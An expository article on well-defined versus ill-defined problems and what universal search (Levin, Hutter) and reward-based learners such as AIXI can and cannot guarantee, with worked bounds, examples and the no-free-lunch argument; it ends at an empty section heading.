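# Ill-defined problems and the limits of universal learning algorithms

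## Well-defined and ill-defined problems, and the argument about them

In the study of problem solving, a well-defined problem has a success criterion that a fixed procedure can apply to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable, or which of two solutions is better. Fuller definitions also require the starting conditions and allowed moves to be stated. An ill-defined problem lacks one or more of these. Computer scientists drew the distinction in the 1950s, when they began to design programs meant to solve problems in general, and psychologists, designers and teachers later adopted it.

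The distinction matters because theorists have since proved guarantees for certain algorithms, notably Leonid Levin's universal search and Marcus Hutter's learning agents, on any problem that has a test for solutions or a reward signal (a running score of how well the learner is doing). Critics answer that many problems people care about have neither.

### Three tasks

Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries. The goal is clear, and the moves are boat trips with one or two people aboard. *Missionaries and Cannibals*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy, describes a compact notation, credited to Saul Amarel, in which three digits give the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000.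 If one missionary and one cannibal cross first, the state becomes 220. The whole puzzle can be solved in eleven crossings. A problem space is a set of states like these, together with the moves between them. Once someone has written it down, a simple program can search it.

Even a textbook example of a well-defined problem depends on people agreeing which moves count. McCarthy imagines a solver who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. When the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Most people don't need these exclusions, because they share a convention that a puzzle contains only what its text and common sense put there. At a real river, McCarthy adds, the absence of a bridge would be a guess that somebody ought to check.

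A composer writing a jazz tune starts with much less. The tune has to be jazz and it has to be good, but there is no procedure for checking either. The moves include any note, rhythm, chord or silence, and the composer can change the moves halfway through by dropping the bar lines. The composer is the first to judge whether the tune works, followed by the players and the audience, and they may disagree. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, quotes the psychologist Walter Reitman on the similar case of a fugue. The composer's main constraint at the outset is that the piece be a fugue, which Reitman called an "open constraint" because it is incompletely specified. The composer generates the other constraints along the way.

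Finding happiness is an even less well-defined problem. People disagree about whether happiness is pleasure, satisfaction with one's life, or something closer to living well, and a person can get exactly what she wanted and then decide she was wrong to want it. The available moves are everything she can do, including learning to want different things. She presumably has the best claim to judge whether she has succeeded, though her friends sometimes disagree. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni used this example in an essay on why intelligence seems to do so little for happiness.

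### What makes a problem well-defined

McCarthy gave the oldest and simplest of the standard definitions in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, a paper of the 1950s. He called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a right solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever. For example, the problem of finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is well-defined because anyone can check the answer, 83 and 97, with one multiplication, though finding it takes longer. Since a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can carry out any such test, McCarthy could restate every well-defined problem in one form: given a machine that computes a function *f* and a desired output *r*, find an input *n* for which *f*(*n*) = *r*.

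In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky adopted much the same definition and concluded that "in one sense, all such problems are trivial," because a blind search through all the possibilities will eventually find a solution if one exists. Neither McCarthy nor Minsky thought such a search was practical. McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay in order, and Minsky estimated that exploring every path through a game of chess would involve some 10^120 move choices.

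A well-defined problem can still be hard, and *Complex Cognition* (2026) makes the same point about designing data-analysis software. The psychologist Stephen Reed, who re-examined Simon's paper four decades after it appeared, counts checkers as well structured because it has clear legal moves and a clear end. But checkers has 500 billion billion possible positions, and proving that a program could play it without ever losing took hundreds of computers nearly two decades.

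McCarthy closed his paper by remarking that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined in his sense. He meant problems with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. The jazz tune fits this description. Minsky considered a related case, a device that can only pick the better of two attempts. He wrote that such a comparator does not define a goal, so it cannot by itself make a problem well-defined. But if its preferences are consistent (whenever it ranks A over B and B over C, it also ranks A over C), one can at least set a time limit and have the machine produce the best attempt it can within that limit.

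Simon wanted a richer account of the same distinction, for which he used the terms "well structured" and "ill structured". He listed six conditions and considered a problem well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of them.

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process can apply it. Proofs in formal logic qualify, because a program can check them.
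2. At least one problem space can represent the start, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider. Amarel's three digits do this for the river puzzle.
3. The problem space also represents the moves, including illegal ones that a solver may want to think about. People often look for a proof by working backwards from a line they have not proved yet.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into one or more problem spaces. This is already shaky for theorem proving, where a solver may suddenly see an analogy with some other theorem.
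5. If the solver acts on the real world, the problem space reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Architects can't manage this. Frank Lloyd Wright did not design his roofs to leak, and they often did.
6. All of the above holds in practice, with a feasible amount of computation and search. Chess has a best move in principle, but a program that cannot compute it has to maximise a proxy instead, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the player really wants.

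Very few problems meet all the conditions for being well structured. Designing a house meets none of them at the outset, because the client supplies a budget and a number of rooms, and the architect might consider anything from a truss roof to a geodesic dome, in materials that for Simon include even ice and camel hides. Chess looks well structured when a player considers a single move but ill structured over a whole game, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem. Simon thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, just ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised. He was defending general problem solvers, which he argued had been coping with ill-structured problems all along. According to *Operationalizing the Continuum between Well-Defined and Ill-Defined Problems for Educational Technology* (Le, Loll and Pinkwart, 2013), most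 researchers now accept that problems lie on a continuum between the two types.

A later definition focuses on what the solver has to do rather than on the problem itself. *Concepts, Structures, and Goals* (Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, 2009), which concerns software that teaches subjects such as law, calls a problem ill-defined when essential concepts, relations or criteria are missing, underspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver has to "recharacterize" them. An open-textured concept has no absolute definition. For example, it may be unclear whether a sign banning vehicles from a park also bans a child's scooter. An earlier survey by the same group, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains* (Aleven, Ashley and colleagues, 2006), found that programs deal with such concepts in one of four ways: the programmer imposes a definition,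 the user supplies one, the program reasons from past cases, or the issue is ignored. According to the survey, each approach confines the program to a limited well-defined domain or an ad hoc set of cases.

Recharacterizing is one kind of reformulation, in which the solver changes the terms, the problem space or the criterion of a problem instead of searching within them. *A Deep Dive into Axiomatic Design* (2026) discusses the task "treat cancer", which one person may see as a problem in biology, another as the design of a drug that slows the disease, and a third as a matter of public health. A trial showing that a drug works would solve the drug designer's problem but leave the public-health official's mostly unchanged.

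### Four ways a success criterion can be missing

"There is no criterion" can mean several things, and they leave the solver with quite different work to do.

Sometimes people can apply the criterion to examples but cannot state it. Such a criterion is recognisable, and testing anything against it requires a person. A cook, for example, can taste a soup and know whether it needs something, but could not write down the rule. A commenter in the forum thread *bruteforce music composition* gives a similar account of creative work in general, in which you write or play something, decide if you like it, and go on from there.

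A hidden criterion is fixed but unknown to the solver. For example, your friend knows exactly what she wants for her birthday but refuses to tell you. You have to find out what the criterion is, not invent one. Engineers face a worse version when customers ask for the wrong thing, so the stated criterion conceals the real one. jsd (2003) includes this in a list of ways an assignment can go wrong.

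People settle an open criterion only in the course of the work. Somebody who takes over a bare garden may want "somewhere nice to sit" and discover after a summer of digging that she cares about shade and the smell of lavender. Asking her more questions before she started would not have helped, because there was no answer yet. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a similar claim about social policy. In their account of "wicked problems", summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems*, the information a planner needs to understand the problem depends on the planner's idea for solving it, and the planner has no rule for when to stop.

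People can also disagree about the criterion. Four flatmates may each have a usable but different standard for a clean kitchen. A course text from MIT OpenCourseWare treats this as normal for ill-structured problems. In its account, solutions are better or worse by criteria that some group, such as the problem's stakeholders, has agreed on. This assumes that the group can agree. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, describes objectives that people contest and that change over time, so the criterion is both disputed and open.

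Mixtures like this are common. A jazz composer recognises a good phrase on hearing it, discovers what the tune is about while writing it, and then faces listeners who wanted something else. It isn't clear which description fits happiness. What would make a person happy may already be a fact about her, in which case the criterion is hidden and enough trial and error might uncover it. But if she partly settles it by how she lives, the criterion is open and there is nothing to uncover at the start.

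### The argument and its two conclusions

The critics' argument has four steps.

1. Universal methods need a test or a reward signal.
2. Many real problems come without one.
3. Supplying one is a substantial part of the work.
4. The universal method does not do that part.

People draw two conclusions from this. The strong conclusion is that such learners cannot solve ill-defined problems. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) comes close to this when it claims that AI is excellent at solving problems but cannot independently set new goals for itself. The weak conclusion is only that the mathematical guarantees do not cover ill-defined problems. This follows from steps 1 and 2 alone, and such a learner might still solve many ill-defined problems. The strong conclusion also requires step 4 to hold for anything the learner could do, including learning about human wishes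 along the way.

*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) makes the argument more cautiously. It uses Simon's distinction to contrast mathematical derivations and coding, which language models increasingly handle well, with deciding which scientific problems are worth solving, which is often an ill-structured problem.

Step 1 has to be assessed with theorems, while step 2 depends on studies of particular problems, such as Simon's analyses of house design and chess, and on surveys of whether skill at well-defined problems carries over to living well.

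Step 3 is about how people spend their effort, so testing it requires experiments and observation of people at work. Simon granted that much problem-solving effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards, but he rejected the more extreme claim that structuring is all there is. He and Allen Newell had argued that if it were, a person given a series of tasks of the same type would find only the first one a problem.

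Reports from AI projects are also relevant to step 3. *DIP-AI* (2025) reports interviews with the coordinators of several AI and innovation projects, who had trouble identifying the underlying problem. Its review of earlier studies found gaps in how projects identify metrics and acceptance criteria. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes how ten researchers with doctorates spent two months looking for real-world problems for evaluating AI systems. They wanted problems with some way to verify an answer, but also with depth and practical value, so the two months don't reflect only the difficulty of finding a test.

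The obvious evidence about step 4 is what AI systems do when nobody gives them a finished problem, but it is easy to count results that don't qualify. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) proposes a scale for research in information theory. At level F-0, a human supplies the theorem or conjecture and the system looks for a solution. At F-1, the human supplies a domain or a broad question, and the system proposes a subproblem or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research. At F-2, the system starts from broad guidance, identifies the question itself, and explains why it is new and significant before anyone selects it for further work. Restating a human's problem, or producing a close variant of it, does not qualify as F-2. A proof of a famous conjecture at F-0 is not evidence about step 4, however hard the proof was. The main reply to the whole argument is also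 directed at step 4. It is that defining a problem is itself a task that a general problem solver can take on.

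## Universal search: how one algorithm solves every problem that has a test

The critics first claim that universal methods need a test or a reward signal. Several of the best-known methods do need a test, and the theorems about them show exactly where the methods use it. The theorems also show why hardly anyone runs these methods in their pure form.

### Running the test backwards

In McCarthy's account, solving a problem amounts to running its test backwards. In the factoring example, this means starting from 8,051 and finding its factors, 83 and 97.

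McCarthy showed that a machine can always find a solution by testing candidates, if a solution exists. A test may run forever on a wrong candidate, so a machine that finished each test before starting the next might never reach the right one. The machine has to interleave the tests, for example by giving one step to the first candidate, then two steps each to the first two, then three steps each to the first three. Every candidate eventually gets as many steps as its test needs. If there is no solution, the machine runs forever, and McCarthy noted that no machine can detect this in every case.

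One of McCarthy's improvements was to search through programs instead of answers. The machine runs each program on the problem's data and tests the output. He expected refinements like this to help with difficult problems but to make the search slower to get going. He also saw that no machine could be the fastest on every problem, because a machine that always guesses 83 and 97 is unbeatable when that is the answer. He complained that none of these methods measured partial success, so there was no way to detect when the search was getting close.

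McCarthy (1982), in *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, recalled that the idea "didn't seem promising" even in the summer of 1952, when he wrote the paper (published in 1956). The methods worked backwards from the test and used neither common sense nor facts about the subject. He spent most of his time then thinking about methods that did use facts, but he couldn't yet make them definite enough to write down. He added that some of the paper's methods used the test only by running it on candidates, without examining how it worked, which he compared to having one hand tied behind one's back.

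### Levin's schedule

McCarthy had no good answer to the question of how much time each program should get. Leonid Levin, then a young mathematician in Moscow, published one in 1973. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, write his method as a short program that works in phases:

1. Begin with phase 1.
2. In phase *k*, take every program of at most *k* bits and run it for 2^(*k* − length) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.
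3. Apply the test to anything a program produces, and count the test's steps against that program's allowance.
4. If an answer passes, stop. Otherwise go on to phase *k* + 1, which doubles every allowance, and start again.

Each program therefore gets a share of about 2^(−length) of the time, so one extra bit halves the share. The shares can't add up to more than the whole, provided that no program is the beginning of another. If you toss a coin to produce a random string of bits, the chance that the string begins with a particular 3-bit program is 1/8, or 2^(−3). The string can begin with at most one of the programs, so the chances for all the programs add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality.

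The guarantee on total time takes only a few lines to prove. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version he credits to Ray Solomonoff. Suppose some program of length *L* produces an acceptable answer in *t* steps, including the time to check it.

- Phase *k* takes at most 2^*k* steps in all, because the shares add up to at most 1.
- The program succeeds in the first phase where its allowance, 2^(*k* − *L*), is at least *t*. This is the first phase where 2^*k* is at least 2^*L* × *t*.
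- Since 2^*k* doubles from one phase to the next, it can overshoot that figure by at most a factor of two.
- All the phases up to and including *k* take 2 + 4 + ... + 2^*k* steps, which is less than 2 × 2^*k*.

So the search takes fewer than 4 × 2^*L* × *t* steps. Chedid gets 2 × 2^*L* × *t* because he assumes that the program finishes exactly when its allowance of steps runs out. Either constant matters little compared with 2^*L*.

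The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, even if nobody knows the program in advance, so the tightest bound comes from the program with the smallest value of 2^*L* × *t*. That program need not be the fastest, since a 20-bit program that takes a million steps gives a better bound than a 40-bit program that takes ten. For a given program, 2^*L* stays the same however large the problem gets. Levin's search is therefore optimal in the sense that it slows down at the same rate as the best program for the problem. As the numbers to be factored get longer, for example, the search always takes the same multiple of the best factoring program's time.

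### Twenty bits and a hundred bits

The multiple can be enormous. Take a machine that performs a billion steps a second, and a solver that needs a million steps, including the check. If you already had the solver, you would have your answer in a thousandth of a second. The time it takes to find the answer by universal search depends on the solver's length:

| Length of solver | Steps searched, at most | Time |
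|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.2 × 10^12 | 37 minutes |
| 50 bits | 2.4 × 10^21 | 75,000 years |
| 100 bits | 2.7 × 10^36 | 84 billion billion years |

The last figure is about six billion times the age of the universe, yet 100 bits can encode only about thirteen characters of ordinary text. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times faster can find a solver only about ten bits longer in the same time.

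The method can be made useful by choosing a programming language in which good solvers for the task are short. Schaul and Schmidhuber tried this on logical formulas with 250 variables, where the problem is to find values that make the formula true or show that none exist. Their language contained almost nothing except two existing solvers. One was quick when a solution existed but never stopped when there wasn't one. The other was slower but handled both cases. A two-bit code stood for the slower solver, and the remaining codes for runs of the quick one from different random starting points. On 100 formulas, half of them with no solution, the combination was never more than three times slower than the better of the two solvers.

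That is a good result, but people had already done most of the work by writing the solvers and putting them in the language. A more general language makes the slowdown worse, and anything that reduces the slowdown biases the language towards particular problems. Schaul and Schmidhuber call this trade-off unresolvable.

Solomonoff proposed that the machine build its own language by storing solutions to earlier problems and referring to them by short names. If a 100-bit solver were a chain of five stored programs, each with a 4-bit name, it would shrink to 20 bits and the search would take 37 minutes. The machine would first have to solve the five earlier problems, each of which would also need a test.

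Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, based on a 2021 talk, he points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet people prove theorems, so they presumably have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He admits that this is just a feeling. The mathematical version of his question is whether every algorithm for the hardest search problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely many cases, and it is still open.

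### Translating every search problem into Tiling

Levin's paper is better known for another discovery, that a single problem can stand in for all the others. In *Levin's Great Discoveries*, Lipton (2011) lists the paper's six examples and remarks that the paper contained "not a single proof". One of the examples is the problem now called Tiling. You get a grid whose outer cells already hold whole numbers from 1 to 100, and you have to fill in the rest, following rules about which numbers may sit side by side and which may sit one above another.

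Filling in a grid can solve a factoring problem because a grid can record a computation. Each row is a snapshot of a simple computer's memory, and the row below it is the same memory one step later. What happens in one part of the memory depends only on what is next to it, so rules about neighbouring cells can force each row to follow correctly from the row above. Suppose the computation is the test for factors of 8,051. The border contains 8,051 and, at the bottom, the code for "accepted", and some cells are free for the two factors. Anyone who fills in the whole grid has found two factors and can read them off.

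This is a reduction. Levin's definition requires three fast procedures: one turns the original problem into a Tiling problem, another turns any solution of the original into a solution of the Tiling problem, and the third turns a filled grid back into a solution of the original. Every search problem, meaning one whose solutions a computer can check quickly, reduces to Tiling, so theorists call Tiling complete.

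Levin recalls that he first noticed he could build an optimal algorithm for Tiling, and therefore for every search problem, because every search problem translates into Tiling. His teacher Andrei Kolmogorov thought optimality too abstract but liked the translation and told him to publish that. Levin held off for years while he tried to reduce Tiling to a problem that other mathematicians already cared about. Then he got into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything while he still could. Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search.

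The translation requires a test, because the grid records the test being run. Someone who wants a good jazz tune can't fill in the grid until she has a procedure that accepts good tunes and rejects bad ones.

### Hutter's search through proofs

Levin's method has to check every candidate, which is expensive when checking is slow. Marcus Hutter's example is the multiplication of two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers), where he knew of no way to verify an answer that was faster than the best known way of computing it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gets round this by checking programs instead of answers. The user supplies a formal specification of the function to compute, or simply a slow program that computes it. Three processes then run side by side:

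- The first gets 10% of the machine's time and goes through all possible proofs in a system of formal logic. Whenever a proof ends by establishing that some program computes the specified function within some time bound, the process adds the program and its bound to a list.
- The second, also with 10%, works out what those bounds come to for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
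- The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs the most promising program so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better one turns up, until a program finishes.

Nothing needs to check the final answer, because there is already a proof that the program is correct. If *p* is any program that provably computes the function, and *t*(*x*) is a provable bound on its running time for input *x*, Hutter's procedure finishes within

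5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (time to compute *t*(*x*)) + *c*

steps, where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*. The 5 comes from the third process. Its doubling schedule can waste a factor of four, and it has only four-fifths of the machine, so the total is 4 ÷ 0.8.

Replacing Levin's 2^*L* with 5 moves the extra steps into the additive constant *c*, which grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, *c* is more than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about ignoring constants in theorems. Chedid's variation has no separate additive constant, only a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length. But his derivation assumes that the answer takes longer to compute than the proof takes to find, so the same enormous number becomes a minimum size for the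 problem.

Matrix multiplication is an example. When Hutter wrote, the fastest method he cited took about *n*^2.81 steps. In November 2026 the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported, in a post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that OpenAI claimed to have proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. If the claim is right, and the new methods can be proved correct in Hutter's logic, then his procedure has had essentially the best possible growth rate since 2002, before anyone knew what that rate was. No one could have observed this, because no computer will ever finish the procedure's first 10^300 steps.

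### Mozart and the P versus NP problem

Both theorems leave open whether the best program for a given problem is fast. For many problems, the answer depends on whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) gives the example of a large jigsaw puzzle with 10^1000 possible arrangements. Checking whether the pieces fit is easy, but trying every arrangement is hopeless. Every question in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether every question in NP is also in P. If P equals NP, Levin's search already solves such puzzles quickly in this technical sense whenever they have a solution, because 2^*L* is a constant.

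Most computer scientists think that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computing with only additions and multiplications. Theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ may not be far off. But an Oxford researcher cited in 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, thinks such a proof will still take new mathematical methods.

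The remark about Mozart is older and appears in Aaronson's 2006 blog post *Reasons to believe*, which gives ten arguments for thinking that P and NP differ. In the ninth, he writes that if they were equal there would be no fundamental gap between recognising a solution and finding one, so "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart". Likewise, everyone who could follow a step-by-step argument would be Gauss, and everyone who could recognise a good investment strategy would be Warren Buffett.

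Gauss is the easiest case to defend, because a program can check a proof quickly once mathematicians have fixed a formal system. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, a program could also find any proof of reasonable length. Kurt Gödel wrote in a 1956 letter, which Aaronson quotes, that such a machine could replace the mathematician's effort on yes-or-no questions, though he added in a footnote that he did not mean the choice of axioms.

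For universal search to compose like Mozart, appreciating music has to be a test that takes a musical score and returns yes or no. The test has to be fixed. If you love a piece at first but are sick of it by the tenth hearing, or if writing a symphony changes what you think a symphony should be, the search has no single target. (Whether different judges of music agree is a separate, empirical question.) The test also has to be fast. There may be a fact about whether anyone will want to hear a new symphony in 200 years, but the obvious way to find out is to wait, which is too slow for a search.

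Finally, the test has to be a program, not just a judgment a person can make. If P equalled NP, there would be a fast general method for problems whose test somebody has written out in full, and the method could use the test's inner workings. Nobody has written out a listener's taste, so one can only play her things and ask, which is the handicap McCarthy described. Suppose she would accept exactly one of the 2^300 melodies that can be written in 300 bits, and says only "no" to the rest. Finding it would take about 2^299 attempts on average, whether or not P equals NP. Levin mentions a 1969 theorem of this kind by Michael Dekhtiar. A real listener is more helpful, because she can say that the slow movement drags, but then the search depends on what she can put into words, which P versus NP doesn't affect.

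Aaronson accepts most of this. When a commenter on the 2006 post questioned whether such problems capture creativity in general, he replied that they capture any creativity whose results a computer can check quickly, and agreed that Mozart was "a tougher sell than Gauss and Buffett". In the 2017 survey he writes that if P equalled NP, composing Mozart-quality symphonies would reduce to writing a program that recognises great art. A fast algorithm might also help create that program, for example by training a neural network to imitate the preferences of hundreds of experts. He says that how well the network would judge is an empirical question that mathematics can't answer.

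A solution may pass a test without doing what the searcher wanted. In a draft article, Aaronson imagines using fast search to find the neural network that best predicts past stock prices. A computer can check this quickly, but past prices are a proxy for future ones, and he grants that there is no guarantee the network would beat the market. He also imagines searching for the shortest program that prints the complete works of Shakespeare within 100 million operations. That test is definite, since the output either matches or it doesn't. But the program might just be clever text compression, which wouldn't help anyone who wanted a new play.

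### Where the test comes from

Schaul and Schmidhuber's version of universal search takes as inputs a programming language and a "solution verifier". Hutter's procedure takes the problem's specification, and he writes that "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all." (His learning agents take a reward signal in place of a test, and they need theorems of their own.) So the critics' first step is correct for these methods, and the people who proved the theorems agree with it. The weak conclusion, that the guarantees do not cover problems without a test, follows for these methods. The theorems do not support the strong conclusion, that such problems are beyond machines, because the lack of a guarantee for a problem does not prove that machines cannot solve it.

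A person can serve as the test if they can recognise a solution, but the bound includes the time they take to check each candidate. Suppose a 20-bit program would write a tune you'd like, and you need three minutes to listen to each candidate. The bound allows three minutes for each of 2^20 candidates, which is just over a million, so the 37 minutes in the table become at least six years of uninterrupted listening. You would also have to apply the same standard throughout.

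When the criterion is open, even a search through a finite set of short strings fails. Nautilus' *What Question Will You Be Remembered For* reports that Aaronson once asked whether a program could find a string of 10,000 bits containing more "actionable wisdom" than anyone has yet put into words. There are about 10^3010 strings of that length, each short enough to print on a page or two. A universal search would eventually reach every one, but it would have no test to determine which one to stop at.

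Even in mathematics, where tests are best, somebody has to check that the test is the right one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. But *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the Riemann hypothesis.

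## Reward in place of a test: the master problem of learning

A test is used to judge a finished answer, but many problems never produce one. Someone learning to drive or run a café has a series of better and worse days instead. For such problems, learning theorists replace the test with a reward, a number the learner receives after each action. The learner must maximize the total. Nobody has to define good driving in advance, so reward seems to remove the need for a test.

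### Observation, action, reward

In a blog post called *Specializations of the Master Problem*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford argues that a single problem can encode essentially all learning problems. It is a loop:

1. The learner receives an observation.
2. It chooses an action.
3. It receives a reward.

The loop repeats, and the goal is to maximise the sum of the rewards. For a spam filter, the observation is an email, the action is to keep or delete it, and the reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. For chess, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward is 0 until the end of the game.

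Learning from reward is a master problem in the same sense as Tiling, into which every search problem translates. But Tiling has an optimal algorithm, though an absurdly slow one. Langford points out that nothing in the loop of actions and rewards restricts how rewards depend on actions, so no learner can succeed in general. He proves this with one example, a world where the rewards are unrelated to what the learner does. For instance, if a slot machine pays out on a coin toss whichever lever you pull, there is nothing to learn about the levers.

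The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, generalize this. Averaged over all possible worlds, every learner does equally well. To see why, suppose a machine has two levers, exactly one of which pays a coin each round. The left lever has just paid, and two rounds remain. One player pulls the lever that paid last time, another pulls the one that didn't, and a third always pulls left.

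| Levers that pay in the next two rounds | Copier | Contrarian | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| left, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| right, right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The copier's losses when the levers alternate cancel its gains when the same lever keeps giving the reward. No other rule would do better on average, because whatever has happened so far, the left lever gives the next reward in exactly half of the remaining worlds.

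The result depends on counting every world equally. If levers that keep giving rewards are more common than levers that alternate, the copier does better. So the theorems don't rule out a good general-purpose learner, but any such learner has to favor some kinds of world over others. Langford observes that essentially all forms of life face the master problem and somehow succeed, which would be a miracle if all worlds were equally likely.

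He concludes that progress comes from special cases that are easy enough to analyse and still general enough to be useful. In online learning, for example, actions don't influence later observations or rewards, and the learner finds out afterwards what every action would have earned, as in the lever game. Algorithms for this setting can compete with the best policy in a given set, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The shortfall grows at most with the logarithm of the number of policies, and going from a thousand policies to a million only doubles that logarithm. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the rewards, but it is relative to the policies in the set, so if they are all bad, the learner may be bad too.

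In another special case, actions do affect the future, but each observation contains everything the learner needs to predict what comes next. This is called a Markov decision process, and each observation is called a state. One algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy from an amount of experience proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. That amount is manageable for a board game with a few hundred positions, but far too much for a robot with 100 on/off sensors, which has about 10^30 possible states.

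Several readers of the post objected to the third step of the loop. One, whom others address as Yisong, suggested that the world gives only a response, from which the learner has to infer a reward, because it seems unrealistic to assume direct access to the "true" one. Another agreed that rewards are scarce, since a game often yields a single bit at the end, but added that without at least that bit there is nothing to maximise. Langford accepted that rewards are often ambiguous, but suggested that they are typically clear in aggregate over a long period and that the difficulty is dividing them over shorter ones.

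That works for chess and perhaps for the café, which can measure its profit at the end of the year. It works less well for happiness, because waiting longer doesn't necessarily make an unclear reward clear. A woman of eighty may still be unsure which of her decades was the best.

### AIXI: a bet on simple worlds

Hutter's agent AIXI is an attempt to solve the master problem without narrowing it to a special case. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) introduces AIXI by imagining unlimited computing power. Perfect chess and the hardest search problems would then become trivial, because a program could try everything. Driving a car or surviving in nature would not become trivial, because it is "a challenge itself to well-define" those problems. Hutter concludes that the problem of AI had not been well defined either, and he offers AIXI as a definition.

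AIXI treats every possible world as a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It keeps all the programs that fit what has happened so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), which is also the program's share of the time in Levin's search. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) connects this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. It is also the kind of assumption that the no-free-lunch theorems require. A short program can make the left lever give a reward a thousand times in a row, or make the reward alternate between the levers for a thousand rounds. Most other sequences of a thousand rounds have no program much shorter than the sequence itself, so each gets almost no weight.

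AIXI then plans. Its next action *a* is

*a* = arg max over *a* of [ max over *p* of Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*) ].

Here *p* is a policy that begins with action *a*, and the sum Σ runs over every program *q* that fits the history. The length of *q* in bits is ℓ(*q*), and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward that *p* would earn in *q* between now and some horizon. AIXI scores every policy by its weighted total reward across all the worlds AIXI might be in, then takes the first action of the policy with the highest score. It repeats the calculation at the next step.

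Suppose only two programs fit the history, one with 10 bits and one with 13. The 10-bit program weighs eight times as much. A cautious policy would earn 6 in the 10-bit world and nothing in the 13-bit world, while a bold policy would earn 4 and 30. In units of the smaller weight, the cautious policy scores 8 × 6 + 0 = 48 and the bold policy scores 8 × 4 + 30 = 62, so AIXI chooses the bold policy. If an earlier observation had ruled out the 13-bit program, AIXI would have chosen the cautious policy, which would have scored 48 against 32.

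No computer can run AIXI. Checking whether a program fits the history means running it and waiting for its next output, and, as with McCarthy's tests, no machine can always detect when that output will never come. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimates of the weights approach the right values, but it can never compute how far off they still are. Hutter also describes a computable version that is at least as good as any agent with a program of at most *l* bits and at most *t* steps per action. It needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps per action, so for agents of 100 bits it is about 10^30 times slower than they are.

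Cruder approximations do run. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one of them learned by trial and error, without being told the rules, to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker, all of which come with a score.

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI's guarantee would be weaker than the one for Levin's search. Hutter gives the example of an agent whose first action sends it to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. In one world action 1 leads to heaven, and in another action 0 does. The agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in, so every agent does terribly in one of them. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in some. But in this pair of worlds, an agent is Pareto optimal whichever action it picks, so the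 property doesn't guarantee much. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter conceded that AIXI still lacked a convincing notion of optimality.

### Who sends the reward

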